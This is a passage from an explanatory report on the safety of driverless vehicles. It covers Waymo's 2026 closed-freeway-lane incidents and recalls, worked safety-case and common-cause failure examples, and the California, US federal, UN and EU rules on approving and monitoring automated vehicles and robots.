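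Before the next storms, Waymo acted earlier and suspended all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on 23 November, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Such a pause is a fallback for the whole fleet. Like the backup controller in a safety filter, it has to start while there is still a safe way out, in this case while the streets are clear enough for cars to park or drive to a depot. Pausing earlier leaves people without the service for longer, sometimes because of a storm that turns out to be mild.

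### Into closed freeway lanes

In the freeway incidents, cars usually continued when they should have stopped or left the road. The spring events in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn events come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

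| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What people did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it dealt with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June |
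| 16 to 29 June | Freeway driving resumed from 25 June | Waymo updated the software on 3,871 cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed lanes in eight incidents | On 6 November, police swerved in front of a car that was trying to pass them |
| 9 November | Cars entered closed lanes in three more incidents | California restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide |

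Waymo says its cars entered freeway work zones in May because they failed to recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Prioritising other hazards could lead a car to enter a closed lane to avoid a vehicle it rated as more dangerous. The June software was meant to correct both problems. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may already be in a work zone, and improves the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Outside the software, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures and gave remote agents more scope to help a car that had entered one.

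On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and drove briefly on the shoulder before police blocked its path. Waymo's cars had avoided trouble at dark junctions during the blackout partly by requesting help, but nothing prompts a car to request help in a closed lane if it does not detect anything unusual.

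### Why the fallback never starts

Fallback begins only when something triggers it, such as the car's software detecting a closure, a monitor raising an alarm, or a person noticing the problem and intervening. If the perception software classifies a closed lane as open, the planner finds a clear path, and a safety filter that checks only for collisions doesn't intervene while the lane ahead is empty. The car doesn't request help, so no remote agent looks at it. The car may then drive towards a road crew even though every component after perception is working as designed.

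Improving the fallback therefore does little for closures that the car fails to recognise. In a made-up example, a car recognises 95% of closures and responds correctly to 99% of those. In 1,000 encounters, it misses 50 closures and mishandles about ten that it recognises. A perfect fallback would prevent only those ten of the roughly 60 failures.

A second check can catch some of the work zones that the car misses at first. If the car later notices 80% of those it has entered by mistake, ten of the 50 cases remain. This assumes that the second check looks for workers and machinery rather than the cones the car has already misread. The check also comes late, because the car is already in the work zone and the first reliable sign of it may be the workers themselves. At 29 m/s (65 miles an hour), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 70 metres to stop.

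Information from outside the car avoids some of this dependence. If a road agency reports a planned closure, the operator can keep its cars off that stretch of freeway even if their cameras would have missed the signs. This works less well when the closure schedule changes, and it cannot cover an improvised police operation. The car on Interstate 280 may have treated the patrol vehicles as slow traffic, which it would normally overtake.

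The incidents also occurred in groups. If the eight counted up to 6 November include the three near Burlingame, 18 of the 24 incidents in the spring and autumn counts happened on four days. Several cars meeting the same closure will tend to misread it in the same way, so their errors, like the requests in the blackout, are not independent. The operator can therefore use the first car's mistake to warn all the others, if a person or a monitor notices it in time.

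### Restriction and recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's driverless freeway operations, concluding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars had repeatedly entered work zones despite earlier corrections. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The order covers only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

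Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that none of the closed-lane events behind the November recall had caused a collision or an injury. Its low overall crash rate is not enough to show that the cars are safe in these situations, because the published comparison excludes freeways. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence, because 11 autumn incidents, even if independent, are too few to rule out a collision in nearly one in four closed-lane entries at 95% confidence. Road workers on foot have little protection if a car hits them at speed.

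The effect of the June software is harder to judge. Waymo reported 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The totals are similar, but the cars may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring. A fair comparison would divide the incidents by the number of closures the cars encountered. The update did not eliminate the problem, since incidents still occurred in the autumn.

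On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo's temporary remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a permanent fix. As after the April flood, Waymo could restrict the conditions in which its cars operate much faster than it could correct how they behave.

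### Moving off too soon

The second recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car wrongly treated losing sight of the signal as the end of the instruction. A latched stop, like the latched safety filters described earlier, would keep the car stationary until the officer waved it on or a remote agent confirmed that it could go. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

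Waymo had already recalled its cars for a similar fault near school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes moved off before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or folded away its stop arm. All the affected cars had received new software by the time Waymo filed the report in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the update had failed, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

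Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars now fail at fewer than one school bus in 1,000, according to the formula used earlier for road miles. Waymo could collect those encounters with a specialist behind the wheel, so that children's safety would not depend solely on software that has not yet passed this test.

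## How is it decided that the evidence is enough?

No single test, proof or monitor can show that a machine is safe to deploy, so developers combine the results into one argument, called a safety case. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The country and the type of machine determine whether anyone outside the company has to accept the argument before the machine is deployed.

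### A safety case for a shuttle

In this invented example, a company wants to run driverless shuttles between a railway station and a hospital. The shuttles follow a fixed route in daylight at up to 6 m/s (22 km/h) and stay in the depot when there is snow or ice. The main claim is that they pose no unreasonable risk to anyone on or near the route in these conditions. Nobody can test this claim directly, so the engineers divide it into smaller ones. The table lists those about people who step into the road.

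| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects a person at least 10 metres ahead | 3,000 trials with dummies, none missed | The dummies resemble people on the route | Nobody tried a dummy lying down |
| It stops within 9 metres of detecting a person | A proof | It reacts within half a second and brakes at 3 m/s² | Wet leaves may reduce grip |
| It detects weak brakes in time | Tests of a monitor that compares each stop with the expected one | The shuttle brakes often enough to reveal a fault | The first slippery patch may come in an emergency |
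| After a fault, it stops somewhere acceptable | Trial stops all along the route | Lay-bys are free of parked cars | Delivery vans use the lay-bys |

The 3,000 trials show, with 95% confidence, that the shuttle misses fewer than one person in 1,000, as long as real people are as easy to detect as the dummies. The proof shows that the shuttle will stop with a metre to spare if it detects someone 10 metres ahead. The monitor checks the braking rate that the proof assumes.

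Writing the argument down also exposes gaps. If someone steps out from behind a van five metres ahead, no sensor could have detected them at ten metres. The shuttle can stop within five metres only if it is travelling at about 4.2 m/s or less. The engineers can make it slow down beside parked vehicles, or keep the speed unchanged and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Small doubts add up, so if the engineers are 95% sure of each of the four claims, there could be as much as a 20% chance that at least one is false.

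Safety equipment can also create hazards. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a 2021 crash in which a test car from the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign. A diagnostic check had probably flagged a harmless rounding difference as a location error. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The shuttle's safety case therefore has to cover false alarms from the brake monitor as well as missed faults.

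The people who write a safety case usually want the product to go into service, which can bias them. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious fire hazards. Those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

### What a second layer of protection adds

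Suppose the shuttle's main software fails to brake for a person once in every 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when it needs to brake. A separate emergency braking system also fails once in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same occasion once in a million demands. But if 10% of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance of a joint failure is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

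or about one in 10,000. The shared cause accounts for 99% of that. The table applies the same calculation to a fleet of 50 shuttles that together face 10,000 demands a year.

| Failures with a shared cause | Both systems fail | In the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 demands | Once a century |
| 1% | Once in 91,000 | Once in 9 years |
| 10% | Once in 9,900 | Once a year |
| 50% | Once in 2,000 | 5 times a year |

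Shared causes are easy to overlook because they often lie outside the two systems. If both use the same lidar, one splash of mud can blind them. If both use the same map to ignore objects beyond the kerb, an outdated map can make both ignore a person at a new crossing. One technician may also miscalibrate both.

The engineers can test each system separately with 3,000 demands. To show directly that both fail together less than once in a million demands, they would need about three million demands without a joint failure, which would take the fleet 300 years. They can instead check, with fewer demands, whether the emergency brake works when the main software fails. If it works 30 times out of 30, the share of failures with a common cause is probably below 10%. Observing 30 such failures takes about 30,000 demands, unless the engineers provoke them on a test track, and provoked failures may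 not resemble real ones. A claim of one in a million therefore depends mainly on an analysis of what the two systems share.

### Three tests of sufficient safety

Even with perfect evidence, people would disagree about how safe is safe enough. Possible tests include whether the fleet is safer than human drivers on average, whether it avoids unreasonable risk in every situation anyone can identify, and whether the developer complied with a recognised standard.

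A fleet can pass the average test and fail the situation test, as these invented figures show.

| Where | Miles | Injury crashes, human drivers | Injury crashes, driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 0.1 million | 2 | 20 |
| Everywhere else | 99.9 million | 398 | 60 |
| Total | 100 million | 400 | 80 |

The fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but ten times as many at roadworks. Road workers bear much of that extra risk, and fewer crashes elsewhere do little to protect them. Banning the fleet would return the total to 400 crashes. Keeping it away from roadworks and leaving those miles to human drivers would reduce the total from 80 to 62. California's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving follows similar reasoning.

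The situation test can produce false alarms. If analysts divide the record of a fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers into 100 situations and test each at the 5% level, about five will look more dangerous by chance. Analysts therefore need to choose the situations beforehand or have some other reason to suspect a problem. "Unreasonable" is also a judgement, so two regulators could disagree about the same 20 crashes.

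Compliance is easier to check, but it mostly shows that the developer followed a sound process. A compliant fleet could still have more crashes than human drivers.

Under the new United Nations (UN) rules on automated driving, a system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That standard is higher than the average driver's performance, but harder to measure. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a proposal to treat the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no method would be presumed better than another, so two companies could meet the same rule with quite different benchmarks.

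### What the standards ask for

Four standards cover most of the argument for a road vehicle.

| Standard | Subject | What it asks developers to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether people could control it, then apply stricter methods to the worse ones |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault | Find the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, and show that the risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable |
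| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in AI components | Set safety requirements for the component and its data, test against them, and keep checking after release |
| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous product, including its upkeep | Write a safety case that covers a long list of topics, have it independently assessed, and track whether its claims hold in service |

ISO 26262 covers a failed chip in the shuttle's emergency brake, and ISO 21448 covers the wet leaves. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers training images that contain no wheelchair users. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, also covers matters such as who inspects the tyres.

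ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse shared causes of failure before they treat two components as independent. It also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, the strictest being fewer than one in 100 million hours. None of the four sets an acceptable crash rate for the vehicle as a whole.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. California requires evidence of functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety, in line with "relevant standards and best practices". The first three areas correspond closely to the three ISO documents, but the state's definition of a safety case doesn't name those documents.

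### California's permits

California requires a company to complete at least 50,000 miles of driverless testing before it can deploy driverless cars (California DMV, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*). For heavy trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles with a test driver and 500,000 without. California adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

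The mileage requirement for cars can screen out only very poor systems. A car that crashed ten times as often as the human drivers in the insurers' study would have a 13% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a police-reportable crash. The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case. The DMV approves an application if the company convinces it that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of causing or worsening an injury. It reviews a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and of the evidence, and can choose to consult outside experts. The company certifies that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe.

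Outsiders could also test the vehicles' behaviour directly, as in the Michigan assessment, but the deployment rules do not require this. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the new rules do not change the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies.

The rules also address some of the problems with remote staff and emergencies. Remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence, and they must be able to immobilise the car. The California State Assembly reports that foreign licences count, so companies can keep using staff abroad. The safety case must give the average and maximum communication delays between the car and its remote assistants.

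Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. If officials declare an emergency exclusion zone, the company has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Both limits would have helped in the December 2025 blackout. But the second limit covers only sending the instruction, so a car that is stuck in gridlock or has lost its connection may stay in the zone much longer. The deployment rules set no deadline for clearing the zone.

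### What companies report after deployment

A company with a California deployment permit must give the DMV its federal crash reports, and must keep filing them in the same form even if the federal government stops requiring them. Every quarter it must also report its mileage and any "immobilizations", which are stops in a live lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely.

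That definition leaves out some of the failures described earlier. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, receives remote advice and then drives itself away does not count as immobilised. Many of the stoppages in the blackout may have been like this. A car that enters closed freeway lanes without crashing or getting stuck doesn't appear in these reports either.

The DMV can learn of such cases in other ways. It can demand information about any incident, and it receives a copy of every federal defect report on the day the company files it. Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance for a traffic violation, which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The State Assembly points out that the rules specify no penalty for these notices, although Zhou (2026) describes them as tickets in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles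 to Be Cited*.

Under the previous rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now limit how many cars a company operates, or where, when or in what weather they drive, or require a test driver on board. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it corrected the problem.

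### Federal, UN and EU rules

US federal law has no equivalent of California's permit. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which were written mainly for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and they need an exemption for any vehicle that does not meet them. NHTSA intervenes mostly after vehicles are on the road, through compulsory crash reports, investigations and recalls. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, the agency has asked for views on the UN's draft rules, including how they might relate to future US regulation.

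A UN forum approved those rules in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers' main duties are to have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, credible simulators and test sites, on-board recorders, and continuous monitoring and reporting after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes session reports that say the approach relies more on the safety case and on monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

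The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties.

- **UN Regulation No. 185** is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. An approval authority will check the manufacturer's evidence.
- **Global Technical Regulation No. 26** is for a group that includes the United States and China. It takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

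Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month of the June vote. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

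Negotiators are already working on amendments, and final drafts are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One European Commission proposal would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, as the blackout did.

In the EU, factory and warehouse robots come under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, in most cases the manufacturer assesses the risks, declares that the robot meets the essential safety requirements and attaches the CE mark without outside approval. An independent body has to check machines in which a self-evolving, machine-learning system performs a safety function. A warehouse robot that plans its routes with a neural network but uses a conventional laser scanner to detect people and stop may not need this check. It is less clear whether the check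 is required if a neural network detects people but stopped learning before the robot was sold, because the regulation refers to "self-evolving behaviour".

Where relevant, the regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function. A remote supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine, but may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position.

### When the software changes

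*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that evidence about one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change. Some of the evidence may still apply, though. Suppose the shuttle company retrains the network that detects people. The proof about stopping is still valid because it concerns only braking. But the 3,000 trials with dummies tested the old network, so the engineers have to repeat them or show that the result applies to the new one.

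They can start by running the new network on recordings from the old trials and from the route. An overall improvement is not enough. If the new network corrects ten old mistakes but makes two new ones involving wheelchair users, it may pass the average test and fail the situation test.

The company could then install the update on five of its 50 shuttles, which together face about 1,000 demands a year. If the new network misses one person in 50, there is a 95% chance of at least one miss within eight weeks. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take three years without a miss, and by then the company would probably have changed the software again. A staged release can reveal a serious fault early, but evidence about rare failures has to come from the trials and recordings. The emergency brake should keep its old software in the meantime, because a faulty update to both systems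 would be a shared cause of failure.

Laws on software updates vary widely. UN Regulation No. 156, which already applies in many countries, requires vehicle manufacturers to determine whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and to return to the authority if it does. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which can be digital, but a change the manufacturer planned for in the original assessment doesn't count. In the United States, a vehicle manufacturer can generally update its software without federal permission. If the update corrects a safety defect, the manufacturer has to report it as a recall, and NHTSA can investigate whether the update worked, as it is doing with Waymo's school bus update.

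For a specific list of changes, California requires prior approval, an updated safety case and, for most cars, at least 25,000 more test miles. The list includes new areas, new types of road, a new vehicle model, a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher, and different days or hours of operation. It does not include ordinary software updates, so a robotaxi company would not need approval to replace the software that decides when its cars brake.
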